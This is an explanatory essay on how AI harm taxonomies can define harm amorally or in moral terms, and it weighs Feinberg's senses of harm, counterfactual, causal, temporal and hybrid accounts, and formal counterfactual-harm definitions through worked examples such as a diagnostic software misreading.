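# Amoral and moralised definitions of harm in AI safety taxonomies

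## What are the two notions of harm?

In AI safety, researchers, companies and regulators use harm taxonomies, which are ordered lists of kinds of harm, to identify a system's risks, record what has gone wrong and compare risks. The entries range from physical injury and lost income to discrimination and invasion of privacy. Every list rests on some notion of harm, usually an unstated one. Under the amoral notion (also called "non-moralised"), a person is harmed when something makes them worse off, or leaves them badly off, whether or not anyone acted wrongly. Under the moralised notion, harm is defined partly in moral terms. In some versions, a setback is a harm only if it is unjust or violates a right. In others, the violation is itself a harm, even if the victim ends up no worse off.

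The amoral notion of harm counts setbacks whether or not they are wrongful, while one kind of moralised notion counts only wrongful ones. Suppose a firm has to cut staff and uses an automated system to review everyone's work. The review is accurate, and the firm applies fair criteria equally to everyone. The employee ranked lowest loses her job, and with it her salary and perhaps her career. She has suffered a harm on the amoral notion, possibly a grave one, but not on this moralised notion, because the firm gave her everything it owed her. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, use a case of this kind to show that an automated decision can harm someone without wronging them. Two people who agree on all the facts of the layoff could therefore classify it differently, since a taxonomy based on the amoral notion would list it under loss of livelihood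 and one based on the moralised notion would leave it out.

### Worse off, and wronged

"Worse off" compares a person's actual condition with another condition of the same person, called the baseline. For the employee, the obvious baseline is the life she would have had if the firm had kept her on. Philosophers disagree about which baseline is right in general, and whether something counts as a harm can depend on which one is chosen.

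The comparison concerns her well-being, or how well her life goes for her. According to PhilPapers' *Well-Being*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, things that lower your well-being are bad for you, harm you, or have "prudential disvalue" for you. "Prudential" here refers to what is good or bad for a particular individual, and has little to do with caution. This is distinct from what is morally right or wrong and from what is good or bad impersonally. *Harm as negative prudential value* points out that a film can be bad without being bad for anyone. The paper reserves harm for beings whose lives can go better or worse for them, so one can damage a toaster but not harm it.

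Many writers on harm speak of interests where others speak of well-being. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, defined an interest as a stake, meaning that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He conceded in a footnote that the definition is circular, because it requires already understanding gain and loss, but he still thought it useful. His "welfare interests" are interests in things that people need whatever else they want, such as health and enough money. His "ulterior interests" are longer-range aims, such as raising a family, writing a book or building a dream house. Losing a salary sets back both kinds of interest for the laid-off employee, because the salary also paid for the longer-range aims.

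Wanting something is not enough to create an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may badly want his team to win, but Feinberg thinks a defeat will usually disappoint him without his having lost anything. On Feinberg's account, disappointment and frustration are often not harms, which matters for lists of AI harms because many of them include distress and offence.

To wrong a person is to treat her in a way that violates what she is owed, whether or not it leaves her worse off. A wrong in this sense requires both someone who commits it and a victim, so a person can act badly without wronging anyone in particular.

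To show how much moral and prudential assessments can differ, Feinberg imagined a man who is greedy, vain and cold-hearted, is clever enough to prosper by dishonesty, and is content. Such a man is "both evil and well off". His character is a bad thing, and it would be better if he improved, but on Feinberg's view his vices do not harm him unless he has some stake in being good. Feinberg thought that saying otherwise encourages people to talk as if being well off were the only good.

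### Feinberg's senses of "harm" and the harm principle

The most cited treatment of harm in this literature supplies material for both notions. Feinberg (1984), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 1*, a book better known by its subtitle *Harm to Others*, distinguished three senses of the word. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, gives the wording of each:

- Damage to things. If someone breaks a window, people may say that the window was harmed, but Feinberg regarded this as a "derivative and extended sense". The one who suffers harm is the window's owner.
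- A setback to an interest, or in Feinberg's words "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". Nothing in this sense requires that anybody did wrong.
- Wronging. Here, to say that A harmed B is to say much the same as that A wronged B, or treated him unjustly.

Feinberg wanted a definition of harm for his harm principle, which concerns when the law may restrict people's liberty. It holds that the need to prevent harm to people other than the actor is "always an appropriate reason for legal coercion". Edwards's *Harm Principles* shows how this differs from the older and stricter principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). For Mill, preventing harm to others is the only purpose that can justify coercing someone. For Feinberg, it is one good reason among others. It is not necessary, because he also allowed the state to prohibit some seriously offensive conduct, and it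 is not sufficient, because a law that prevents harm may still be too vague or violate a basic right.

In the harm principle, Feinberg used "harm" for the overlap of the second and third senses: "only setbacks of interest that are wrongs, and wrongs that are setbacks to interest". One of his examples shows why a setback alone is not enough. If a person is so frail that a sneeze could blow him over, the fall would set back his interests, but he cannot demand that the government suppress other people's vigorous and normally harmless activities to protect him. As Cohen reads the example, the sneezer has not wronged him, and so has not harmed him in the sense that could justify interference.

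The overlap is thus a moralised definition, made for deciding when the state may use force. It may not suit other purposes, and Feinberg did not confine the word to it. In *Harm and Self-Interest* he remarked that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, although in the usual legal sense a person suffers harm only when human beings, himself included, invade his interests. The amoral sense is hard to do without even in arguments about the limits of law. Edwards counts the effects of punishment as harms, such as years lost in prison, broken families, and a criminal record that keeps someone out of work. He adopts the view that whatever diminishes a person's prospects in life harms that person. If only wrongful setbacks were harms, a deserved prison sentence would do the prisoner no harm, and it would be awkward to describe the damage punishment does.

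Because of this history, a writer who takes a definition of harm from Feinberg can adopt a notion they didn't intend. He can be accurately cited both for "a setback to interests", which is an amoral notion, and for "a wrongful setback to interests", which is a moralised one.

### The four combinations

Since being worse off and being wronged are separate matters, there are four ways to combine them.

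| | Someone wrongs the person | Nobody wrongs the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is worse off** | Harm and wrong: an assault | Harm only: losing a fair contest |
| **The person is no worse off** | Wrong only: a harmless trespass | Neither: a welcome gift |

Every definition of harm includes assault, which both sets back the victim's interest in not being physically hurt and violates her rights. *The nature and disvalue of injury* keeps the word "injury" for this combination and treats its two parts as distinct evils: harm, which damages a person's interests, and wrong, which shows disrespect for her as a moral equal. On that account, the disrespect does not count as further damage to her interests.

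A runner who trains for years and loses a fair race has suffered a wrongless harm, and so has the employee in the opening case. Wrongless harms also include some of the worst things that can happen to people. In Cohen's example, Joe kills Nancy because she was trying to kill him. Nancy has lost everything she had a stake in, and if Joe's defence was justified, he did not wrong her.

The harmless wrong is the most disputed of the four. In *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, Healey (2017) discusses a well-known example by the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, Ripstein enters your home using burglar's keys that don't mark the lock. He naps in your bed, wearing clean pyjamas and a hairnet, then leaves. You are no worse off by any ordinary measure, yet he has plainly wronged you. Diberardino and colleagues note that a hiring system can also wrong someone without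 harming her, as when it rejects an applicant because she belongs to a protected group, but she never wanted the job and happily accepts another.

One reply is that the intruder did set back an interest, your interest in controlling what happens in your home. Cohen gives this reply when he says that a visitor who starts making an unwelcome speech in his house harms him, though too slightly for the police to bother with. If the reply works in every case, the "wrong only" cell is empty, and an amoral list of harms would cover every wrong without mentioning wrongs.

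There is reason to doubt that it works in every case, because an interest posited only so that a wrong can set it back explains nothing. Healey makes this point against the philosopher David Owens, who held that people have an interest in the bare fact that certain acts wrong them. Healey compares this with the claim that a man on another continent has an interest in your not singing a nursery rhyme. Anyone can assert such an interest, but they must still show how the singing makes the man's life go worse. An interest in control over one's own home is more credible, and Healey has some sympathy with it, but he suspects that people are surer that the nap is a wrong than that it sets anything back. His alternative gives interests an indirect role. Because people have interests in privacy and autonomy, they can reasonably insist on a rule against entering homes without permission, and whoever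 breaks the rule wrongs the owner even when the breach leaves the owner no worse off. This seems the better account of the nap, which then still belongs in the "wrong only" cell.

The amoral notion of harm covers the whole top row of the grid, both assaults and lost races. Feinberg's overlap covers only the assault. A notion on which every wrong is a harm in itself covers the left-hand column, which includes the nap but not the lost race. Two people could therefore both say they hold a moralised notion of harm and still disagree about whether the trespasser's nap counts as a harm.

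### Risk, hazard and the steps of risk assessment

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", so the definition depends on what "harm" means. Habli writes that engineers who work on safety-critical systems have traditionally used the word for physical damage, first to human health and then to property, and have more recently included damage to psychological health and the environment. People discussing AI often stretch the word to cover discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli calls these "harms or wrongs" and does not settle which they are. Elsewhere he uses "harm" amorally, as when he says that a surgeon's incision is an intended physical harm that the expected benefit may justify.

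A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. Habli's example is a driving system that misclassifies a "slow down" sign in fog. The misclassification is the hazard, and the harm is whatever happens to people if the car then goes too fast. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the usual formula multiplies the two:

risk = likelihood × severity

By this formula, a 1 per cent chance of a harm of severity 100 is as large a risk as a harm of severity 1 that is certain to happen. The formula needs a scale of severity, and nobody can place a loss on that scale before deciding that it is a harm.

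Risk assessment usually has three steps. In the first, identification, people list what could go wrong and whom it could affect, often using a taxonomy as a checklist. In the second, analysis, they estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. In the third, evaluation, someone decides whether the resulting risks are acceptable. For the firm with the automated review, people would list loss of employment during identification. During analysis, they would estimate how many employees will lose their jobs and how long those employees will be out of work. During evaluation, someone would consider whether the layoffs are fair, what the firm owes the people it dismisses, and whether it should go ahead.

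Habli treats the last of these steps as social rather than technical. He asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and in light of what other considerations, and wants the people affected to help answer. He also doubts that the earlier estimates are purely objective, because many of the uncertainties behind them are hard to quantify. Still, moral judgement has an obvious place at the end of the steps, which suits an amoral notion of harm. An assessor can list "loss of employment" as a harm before anyone has decided whether the layoffs are just. Under Feinberg's overlap, the loss counts as a harm only if the layoffs are unjust, so the assessor has to answer the moral question at the first step.

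Anyone who draws up a taxonomy of AI harms has to choose which notion of harm to use, and the choice bears on whether risks can be classified first and judged morally afterwards. Very small, widespread harms make that question difficult. If a system wastes three seconds for each of a million people, someone has to decide whether to list that as a harm, and it is not clear that this decision can be left to the moral evaluation. If many systems together slowly worsen a social group's prospects, there may be no single person whose loss can be identified and no single firm that caused it.

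## How can harm be defined without moral terms?

Philosophers who want to define harm without moral terms disagree mainly about which baseline to use. Ben Bradley reviewed their proposals in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) and set seven tests for a good account of harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, goes through them:

- Extensional adequacy. The account should fit the clear cases, without implying harm where there plainly is none or missing it where there plainly is some.
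- Ontological neutrality. Many sorts of beings, not only healthy adult humans, can cause harm and suffer it.
- Amorality. The account should not presuppose that harming is morally wrong.
- Unity. It should explain what all harms have in common instead of just listing them.
- Axiological neutrality. It should not depend on one theory of well-being, such as the theory that only pleasure is good for people.
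- Prudential importance. Harm should be something worth caring about when a person thinks about her own good.
- Normative importance. Harm should be the kind of thing that moral rules could sensibly forbid people to do.

Bradley meant the list as a starting point, and Rabenberg treats the tests as guidelines rather than strict requirements.

The amorality test excludes all moralised notions of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, endorses Bradley's arguments for it. Moralised definitions leave out the harm done by earthquakes and by justified self-defence. Also, a boulder that falls on a woman harms her in the same way whether or not someone pushed it, and the only difference a push makes is that someone is to blame. Hanna thinks people easily overlook this because they are quicker to call an act harmful when they believe it was wrong or done with bad intentions.

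An ontologically neutral definition of harm does not restrict what kinds of things can suffer or cause harm. A newborn or a mouse can suffer harm, and software can cause it without being capable of wrongdoing.

Prudential importance is harder to apply. Rabenberg accepts the test if it excludes only things that it makes no sense to care about. He thinks it is too strict if it also excludes things that deserve very little care, because minor harms would then not count as harms. He has a similar worry about normative importance. Plausibly, there is always some moral reason not to harm people, but a stronger link between harm and moral rules would be hard to reconcile with the amorality test.

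### The counterfactual comparative account

Most of the debate starts from the counterfactual comparative account. In Hanna's formal version, an event *e* is overall harmful for a person *S* if and only if *S* fares better in the closest possible world without *e* than *S* actually does as a result of *e*. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest is the one most similar to the actual world.

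Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, state the account in terms of degree, so that an event is harmful to the extent that the person would have been better off without it. The size of a harm is then a difference in well-being:

harm of *e* to *S* = (*S*'s well-being without *e*) − (*S*'s well-being with *e*)

A positive result means the event harmed the person, a negative result means it benefited her, and zero means it did neither.

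Suppose a hospital uses software to identify infections from scans. The software misidentifies a patient's infection, so her doctor prescribes the wrong drug, which permanently damages her joints. Her well-being over the following years is 70 on some scale. If the software had read the scan correctly, she would have received the right drug and her well-being would have been 85. The misreading therefore harmed her by 85 − 70 = 15. Calculating this figure doesn't require deciding whether the manufacturer was negligent or whether the hospital should have bought the software.

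The account concerns overall harm, but an event can harm someone in one respect, or "pro tanto", and still leave her better off overall. Thieme's example, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, is a vaccination that hurts a student's arm but saves her from an illness. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in another article titled *Harm*, suspects that this distinction confuses harm itself with morally permissible harm. On her view, a surgeon can harm a patient and be justified in doing so. Habli describes a surgical incision the same way. Entries in a harm taxonomy are nearly always harms in some respect, so "physical injury" belongs on the list even though some injuries leave people better off overall.

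### Pre-emption

Now add another fault to the example. Before writing its report, the software looks up the name of each infection in a table, and the table contains an error that would have turned the correct reading into the same wrong diagnosis. Because the software misread the scan, the table error made no difference. But if it had read the scan correctly, the patient would have received the same wrong drug and ended up at 70 anyway. So the formula gives:

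harm of the misreading = 70 − 70 = 0

The table error did no harm either, because without it the misreading would still have left the patient at 70. Her joints are damaged, yet on the counterfactual comparative account neither fault harmed her. If the table error alone would have led to an even worse drug and left her at 60, the harm from the misreading is 60 − 70 = −10, so the misreading benefited her.

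Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem, because one cause acts before another can. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* discusses the best-known example, an imagined case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. The basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher and chokes him, but would have dismembered him had he not been taking anger-management classes. The choking left the philosopher better off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that it did him no harm. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) generalises from Norcross's case, arguing that the more malevolent a person is, the more likely the account is to classify his cruel acts as benefits, because he would probably have done something worse.

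One could reply that the two software faults together harmed the patient, since she would have been at 85 if neither had occurred. That may be right, but it raises the separate problem of harms with joint causes, and the choking would still count as harmless. The account also counts some failures to benefit people as harms, though this objection depends on the choice of baseline.

### Other alternatives to compare with

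Some philosophers still compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but change which alternative they use. Fred Feldman, whose view Immerman discusses, distinguishes broader and narrower descriptions of an event. Described as "the software misread the scan", the event made no difference to the patient, but described as "the software gave a wrong diagnosis", it made her worse off by 15. Immerman objects that this approach counts Knight's attack as harmful but not his choking the man, although the choking crushed the man's windpipe.

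Hanna proposes comparing Knight's act with what he would have done if he had not intended to hurt anyone. This correctly counts the act as harmful, since Knight would presumably have walked away. Immerman replies by imagining a deluded Knight who believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. Without the intention to hurt, this Knight would have used the bat instead, and the choking would again count as harmless. Hanna's proposal is also of little use for software faults, which involve no intention.

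Immerman's own proposal, the "worse than nothing" account, is simpler. An act harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would have been if the agent had done nothing to him. If Knight had done nothing, the philosopher would have gone about his day in peace, so the choking harmed him. The account is also meant to cover events such as a falling branch, so one can apply it to the patient's case. If the software had produced no report, the doctor would have read the scan herself and prescribed the right drug, and the patient would have been at 85. The software therefore harmed the patient despite the table error.

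The result changes if the table error is in the hospital's records system, which handles every diagnosis, including the doctor's own. Then the patient would have been at 70 even if the diagnostic software had done nothing, so the worse than nothing account again implies no harm. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, discuss a similar case, in which Knight chokes a man whom Knight's brother would otherwise have choked. They still find it fairly persuasive as a counterexample, but admit that a defender of the account could reasonably accept the verdict of no harm, because the man was already going to be choked.

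They put more weight on cases where someone does two things at once. In one, Alexandra kicks Brianna while singing her a very nice song. The kick lowers Brianna's well-being by 10 and the song raises it by 15. If Alexandra had done nothing, Brianna would have been 5 worse off, so on Immerman's account the kick did not harm her. This is a serious problem for anyone assessing AI systems, which often do several things for the same person. A diagnostic tool could miss one disease and catch a worse one, and on this account missing the first would not count as harm.

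Thieme thinks it is a mistake to compare every act with whatever would have happened otherwise. He starts by asking whether a person's life is close enough to the best available one to be worth wanting for her own sake. To answer this, he sorts the possible outcomes into an upper group, where how she fares is more like the best outcome than the worst, and a lower group, which contains the rest. An act harms her overall if it ensures that she ends up in the lower group.

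His example is a rising film star, Jack, who gets only villains' parts in second-rate films after Jill punches and disfigures him. Jill could have left him alone, but if she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead. Jack's life after the punch is more like the one in which he is shot than the one in which Jill leaves him alone, so the relevant comparison is between attacking him and not attacking him. Punching is a way of attacking, so the punch harmed him. If we treat the software as if it were an agent, we get the same result for the patient. 85 is in the upper group and 70 is in the lower, whichever fault leads to it, so the misreading harmed her.

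Thieme's account also has odd results. He describes an investor who would do very well by holding her position, but instead puts money into a company and loses slightly. Two other investments would have ruined her. Her outcome is in the upper group, so Thieme concludes that the investment benefited her overall, even though holding would have been better. On this account, whether a small loss is a harm or a benefit can depend on how bad the other options were, which makes the account poorly suited to assessing small harms. It also covers only the acts of a single agent so far. If the table error is in the hospital's records system, the patient ends up at 70 whatever the diagnostic software does, and by Thieme's rule for such cases the software does not harm her. He expects that he can extend the account to other events and to groups of agents.

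### Does the answer depend on the conversation?

Norcross concluded from cases like Knight's that no single alternative is the right one. On his contextualist view, which Eggleston describes in order to criticise, saying that an act harmed someone means that it left him worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation helps to determine which alternative that is. Suppose Norcross's father leaves him half of the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing how he treated his father can truly say that it benefited him.

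Eggleston finds it hard to believe that whether an act counts as a harming depends on the conversation in which it is discussed. If it did, someone could truly say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but it was not a harming." He thinks this sounds as plainly false as the same sentence about whether the act took place in Colorado. People who say "here" know that its reference changes with the speaker's location, but nobody seems to know that "harm" works in a similar way. On this view, someone who knew everything about an act and its effects would also still have to find out about the conversation before she could say whether the act was harmful.

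Norcross and Eggleston also disagree about a case with a hundred buttons. A victim will suffer agony if nobody presses anything. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, and each lower number reduces it further, down to 0, which prevents it altogether. A passer-by presses 99. Norcross thinks she clearly harmed the victim, since she could have pressed 0. Eggleston thinks she benefited him slightly but behaved monstrously. He then adds some buttons that would make the agony worse. Pressing 99 now looks more like a benefit, even though it has the same effect on the victim as before. A view therefore seems unstable to him if adding buttons can change its answer about whether she harmed the victim.

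Eggleston's objections to contextualism are good. He agrees that the Knight case refutes the closest-world version of the standard account, and he defends a version that compares the act with the agent's being inactive or absent. But this version seems open to the same objection as Immerman's account. If Alexandra had been absent, Brianna would have had no song, so the kick would again count as harmless.

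Norcross holds that the fundamental facts about harm are comparisons with particular alternatives, which suggests a way of reporting incidents. An investigator could report that the misreading left the patient 15 worse off than she would have been with working software, and no worse off than with the table error alone. Both statements are true, and neither requires the investigator to decide which alternative is the right one for comparison.

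### Causes, earlier states and thresholds

The patient would have been no better off without the misreading, yet it is natural to say that the misreading caused her injury. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) bases its definition of harm on this observation. The philosopher David Lewis used pre-emption cases to argue that one event can cause another that would have happened anyway, and the paper applies this argument to harm. In an example from Bradley, Batman has a fatal heart attack when a cannonball was about to kill him. The paper's model represents death by heart attack and death by cannonball as separate variables, so the heart attack counts as the cause of death. It harms Batman because it causes his well-being to be lower than a default level. If the patient's default well-being is 85, the misreading harmed her in the same way. However, someone has to set the default, which amounts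 to choosing a baseline.

Northcott's *Harm and Causation* also defines harm as being caused to be worse off, and explicitly contrasts alternatives. Causal accounts also face counterexamples. In an example from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs when he would otherwise have given him an even better set. On a simple causal account, an event harms someone if it causes a state without which they would have been better off. Batman's gift caused Robin to have the very good clubs, and without them Robin would have had the better ones, so the account absurdly counts the gift as a harm.

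Another option is to compare the person's condition now with her condition before, rather than with what it would have been otherwise. If the patient was at 80 when she came to the hospital and is now at 70, she has lost 10, and neither the table error nor the records system affects that figure. Philosophers have usually dismissed this temporal comparison because of cases such as a dying patient whose doctor slows her decline. She is worse off after the treatment than before, but the doctor has not harmed her.

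In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) answers that the objection conflates two questions, whether someone suffers harm and whether someone else harms her. The dying patient does suffer harm, because she is getting worse, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed her. Unruh applies the same distinction to pre-emption. If Al breaks Tim's nose, and somebody else would have broken it anyway, Tim still has a broken nose and is in a harmed state, whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

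Johansson and Risberg raise a different problem. A mother gives her son, who is recovering from a long illness, a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before, so the temporal comparison shows no loss, but he would have recovered without the drug. Unruh replies to a similar case that the patient is worse off than before he fell ill, and that prolonging the illness makes the harm more severe. She concedes that this reply fails for someone born with a painful condition, who was never better off.

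A non-comparative account works better for that person, because harm then depends only on whether someone is badly off. Seana Shiffrin holds that a harm is a state that clashes severely with a person's will or cuts her off from it. Chronic pain usually qualifies, whatever would have happened otherwise, so the patient has suffered harm with or without the table error. Rabenberg argues that the account is too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because mice can suffer harm, though he doubts that they have wills, and because someone who breaks your arm while you are unconscious and mends it before you wake has harmed you without interfering with your will. It is too broad because a child who is told to stop playing in the mud may find this severely at odds with her will, though it does her no harm.

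A broader version replaces the will with a list of components of well-being, such as health and friendship, and counts a person as harmed when one of them falls below an acceptable level. This handles the mouse and the broken arm, but excludes losses that leave a person above that level. Rabenberg thinks that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed slightly, and that a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence is also harmed. Shiffrin denies that the billionaire is harmed. Whether the patient counts as harmed depends on the threshold. If it is 50 on the scale used here, a patient at 70 has suffered no harm, even when the misreading is the only fault.

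Unruh combines the two kinds of test. Where *W* is a person's welfare, *T* a threshold and *C* a comparative baseline, the general form is:

*S* suffers harm if and only if *W* < *T* or *W* < *C*

In Unruh's own version, *T* is the neutral point between a life going well and a life going badly, and *C* is the person's earlier well-being. The person born in pain meets the first condition. The injured genius meets the second, as does the patient, who has fallen from 80 to 70. Unruh denies that this is just two definitions joined by "or". In both cases, she argues, something has adversely affected the person's actual welfare, which is not true of someone who merely misses out on a benefit.

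The hybrid account gives the most believable verdicts so far, partly because its scope is narrower. In a follow-up article, Unruh stresses that it covers what it is to suffer harm, not what it is to harm someone. It implies that the patient has suffered harm but leaves open whether the misreading harmed her, which the hospital and the manufacturer will want to know.

Johansson and Risberg try to answer that question with a short definition: an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects her well-being. They argue that "adversely affects" cannot be reduced to a statement about what would have happened otherwise. A stock-market crash damages the economy even if another crash would have done as much damage. If the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, when he would otherwise have sprayed both, he has still adversely affected Batman. Their definition also excludes some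 cases that the counterfactual comparative account wrongly counts as harm. Suppose an all-knowing being believes that Robin is in pain, and would have lacked that belief only if Robin were not in pain. Robin would then have been better off had the belief not existed, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the belief harms him, even though it plainly has no effect on him.

Under this definition, the misreading harmed the patient but the table error did not, because it never affected her. However, Johansson and Risberg do not analyse "adversely affects", and they allow that their account may be less illuminating than its rivals. Someone unsure whether the misreading harmed the patient will be about as unsure whether it adversely affected her. The definition also lacks the formula for severity that a risk assessor needs.

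### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

The objections so far concern unusual cases. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, Wingårdh (2026) argues that these accounts also fail in most ordinary cases. According to Wingårdh, in a typical case of harm it isn't true that the victim would have been better off without the event, but it also isn't true that the victim would not have been better off. If so, most cases of harm don't meet a condition that counterfactual accounts require.

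Peet and Pitcovski raised a related worry, based on physics. If physical processes involve chance in the way the best current theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals the value of any event for a person is indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The patient's 85 was based on the assumption that everything would go well after a correct diagnosis. She might instead have had a fatal reaction to the right drug, or met someone in the waiting room who changed her life. They think the account can avoid this result only by adopting a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical scenarios.

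This objection weakens claims about individuals more than it weakens risk assessment. An assessor can compare thousands of patients whose scans the software misread with similar patients whose scans it read correctly, and report that the first group does 15 points worse on average. That supports the claim that misreadings raise the risk of a worse life, even if there is no fact about how a particular patient would have fared. But it does not show that the misreading harmed that patient, and a person seeking compensation usually has to show something like this.

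### What a taxonomy loses

Bradley concluded that it is best to "avoid appealing to the notion of harm at all in our moral theorizing". He thought the concept should be abandoned like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. Johansson and Risberg think he gave up too soon, because their short definition was available all along. De Villiers-Botha is also unconvinced that the concept must be abandoned, but she doubts that any account can be neutral about well-being, as Bradley wanted, since people's ideas of well-being already shape their judgements about harm. The figures used here illustrate her point, because nobody can place the patient at 70 without a view on how much painful joints matter.

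The patient's case gives some idea of how much the disagreement would affect a taxonomy. The table shows whether the misreading harmed her or, for the temporal and hybrid accounts, whether she suffered harm.

| Account | Misreading is the only fault | Other fault in the same software | Other fault in the hospital's records system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | Harm of 15 | No harm | No harm |
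| Worse than nothing | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Question-centred, treating the software as an agent | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Temporal comparison and hybrid | Harm, a loss of 10 | Harm, a loss of 10 | Harm, a loss of 10 |
| Non-comparative | Harm if 70 is a bad state | Harm if 70 is a bad state | Harm if 70 is a bad state |
| Negative influence | Harm | Harm | Harm |

The column with a single fault matters most for drawing up a list of kinds of harm, and the accounts nearly agree there. Anyone using them would list lasting injury from a wrong diagnosis, lost jobs and broken legs. Bradley's scepticism is about moral theory, where a principle such as "do not harm" has to give an answer in every case, but a checklist can be useful without doing that.

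The drawbacks appear when people use the taxonomy to record incidents and compare their severity. An investigator who applied the counterfactual comparative account strictly would conclude that neither fault did harm, even though a patient was injured and the software had two defects. Two investigators who agree that there was harm could still record it as 15 or as 10, depending on whether they compare the patient with a correctly treated patient or with her earlier self. Their figures would be comparable only if each recorded which comparison they had used.

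Adding moral terms would not remove these difficulties. Feinberg's definition of harm for the harm principle requires both a wrong and a setback to interests. Knight certainly wronged the philosopher by choking him, but calling this a harm in Feinberg's sense still requires explaining how the choking set back the philosopher's interests, since he would otherwise have lost his arms.

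## Does the choice of baseline bring morality back in?

The counterfactual comparative account does not easily distinguish a harm from a missed benefit. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been delighted with them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, so on this account Batman's decision harmed him. Yet Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem, and Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, ranks it among the most serious challenges to the account.

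A defender of the account can accept that failing to benefit someone harms them. De Villiers-Botha points out that people would then be harming one another almost constantly, since nearly everyone could benefit nearly anyone else in some way, and it would be hard to see why they should try to avoid it. Hanna replies that the account applies only to events, and that doing nothing is not an event. If Batman has $100 in his pocket and never thinks of giving it to Robin, nothing has happened that could harm Robin. De Villiers-Botha objects that this rewards thoughtlessness. Deciding is an event, so a Batman who considers giving the money and decides against it harms Robin, while a more selfish Batman who never thinks of it does not.

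The natural repair is to compare Robin's condition with what he was due, but "due" is a moral term, so this makes the definition moralised. It does classify the cases well. Nobody owed Robin golf clubs, so he was not harmed, whereas a worker whose employer withholds her wages is harmed. Like Feinberg's overlap, however, it leaves out harms that wrong nobody, such as the fair layoff.

### Repairs without a moral term

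De Villiers-Botha explains the golf clubs case differently. She thinks people assume that Robin is doing well and hardly needs the clubs. If instead he is clinically depressed, his psychiatrist has recommended golf, and he can't afford the equipment, it is more plausible that Batman harms him by keeping the clubs. If Robin's need explains the difference, the repair is amoral. But she adds that the verdict is even more plausible if Batman doesn't much need the clubs himself. Batman's needs affect what Robin could reasonably ask of him but not how well Robin's life goes, which suggests that the verdict depends partly on a judgement about what Batman owes.

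Northcott takes an example from the literature on causation that also counts against need as the whole explanation. He goes away and leaves his plants in a friend's care, the friend forgets to water them, and they die. The Queen of England did not water them either, and the local builder did not put up, unasked, a gutter that would have watered them. Any of the three could have prevented the same loss, yet only the friend seems to have harmed him. According to Northcott, this is because people compare what happened with the friend watering the plants, and never think of the Queen doing it. Several kinds of norm guide such choices. People blame a fire on the dropped match because oxygen is always there, a crash on the drunk driver because drunkenness is morally notable, and a power failure on the short circuit because it is a malfunction. With the plants, statistical and moral norms agree,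 since friends who take on a job like this usually do it and ought to. The example therefore shows that the choice of baseline depends on some norm, but not that the norm is a moral one.

*What it means for an event to harm* proposes a historical baseline, which compares a person's condition with their past and so needs no norm. Robin had no clubs last week and has none now, so he has lost nothing. But this baseline misses blocked improvements, as it did with the mother's drug that made her son's symptoms permanent. A benefits system that wrongly rejects a first-time applicant would count as harmless, because she is no poorer than before. A taxonomy should cover such cases, since withheld help is a common complaint against automated systems.

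### A default action

Two groups of researchers have written formal definitions of harm for use with AI systems, and both definitions require the user to supply the baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so an algorithm that scores treatments only by survival rates them equally, although doctors prefer the first.

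Their definition separates the two by comparing each patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action. Where *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, and nothing is uncertain, it comes to:

harm = max{0, *U*(default action) − *U*(actual action)}

Where the outcome of the default action is uncertain, they average over the possible outcomes. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and no treatment is the default, Treatment 1 does no harm because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for Treatment 1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the gain in survival over no treatment.

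A designer can then make a system averse to harm by having it maximise *U* − λ*h*, where *h* is the harm and λ sets how heavily harm counts. With any positive λ, the system chooses Treatment 1. The default therefore affects what the system does as well as how people later describe it.

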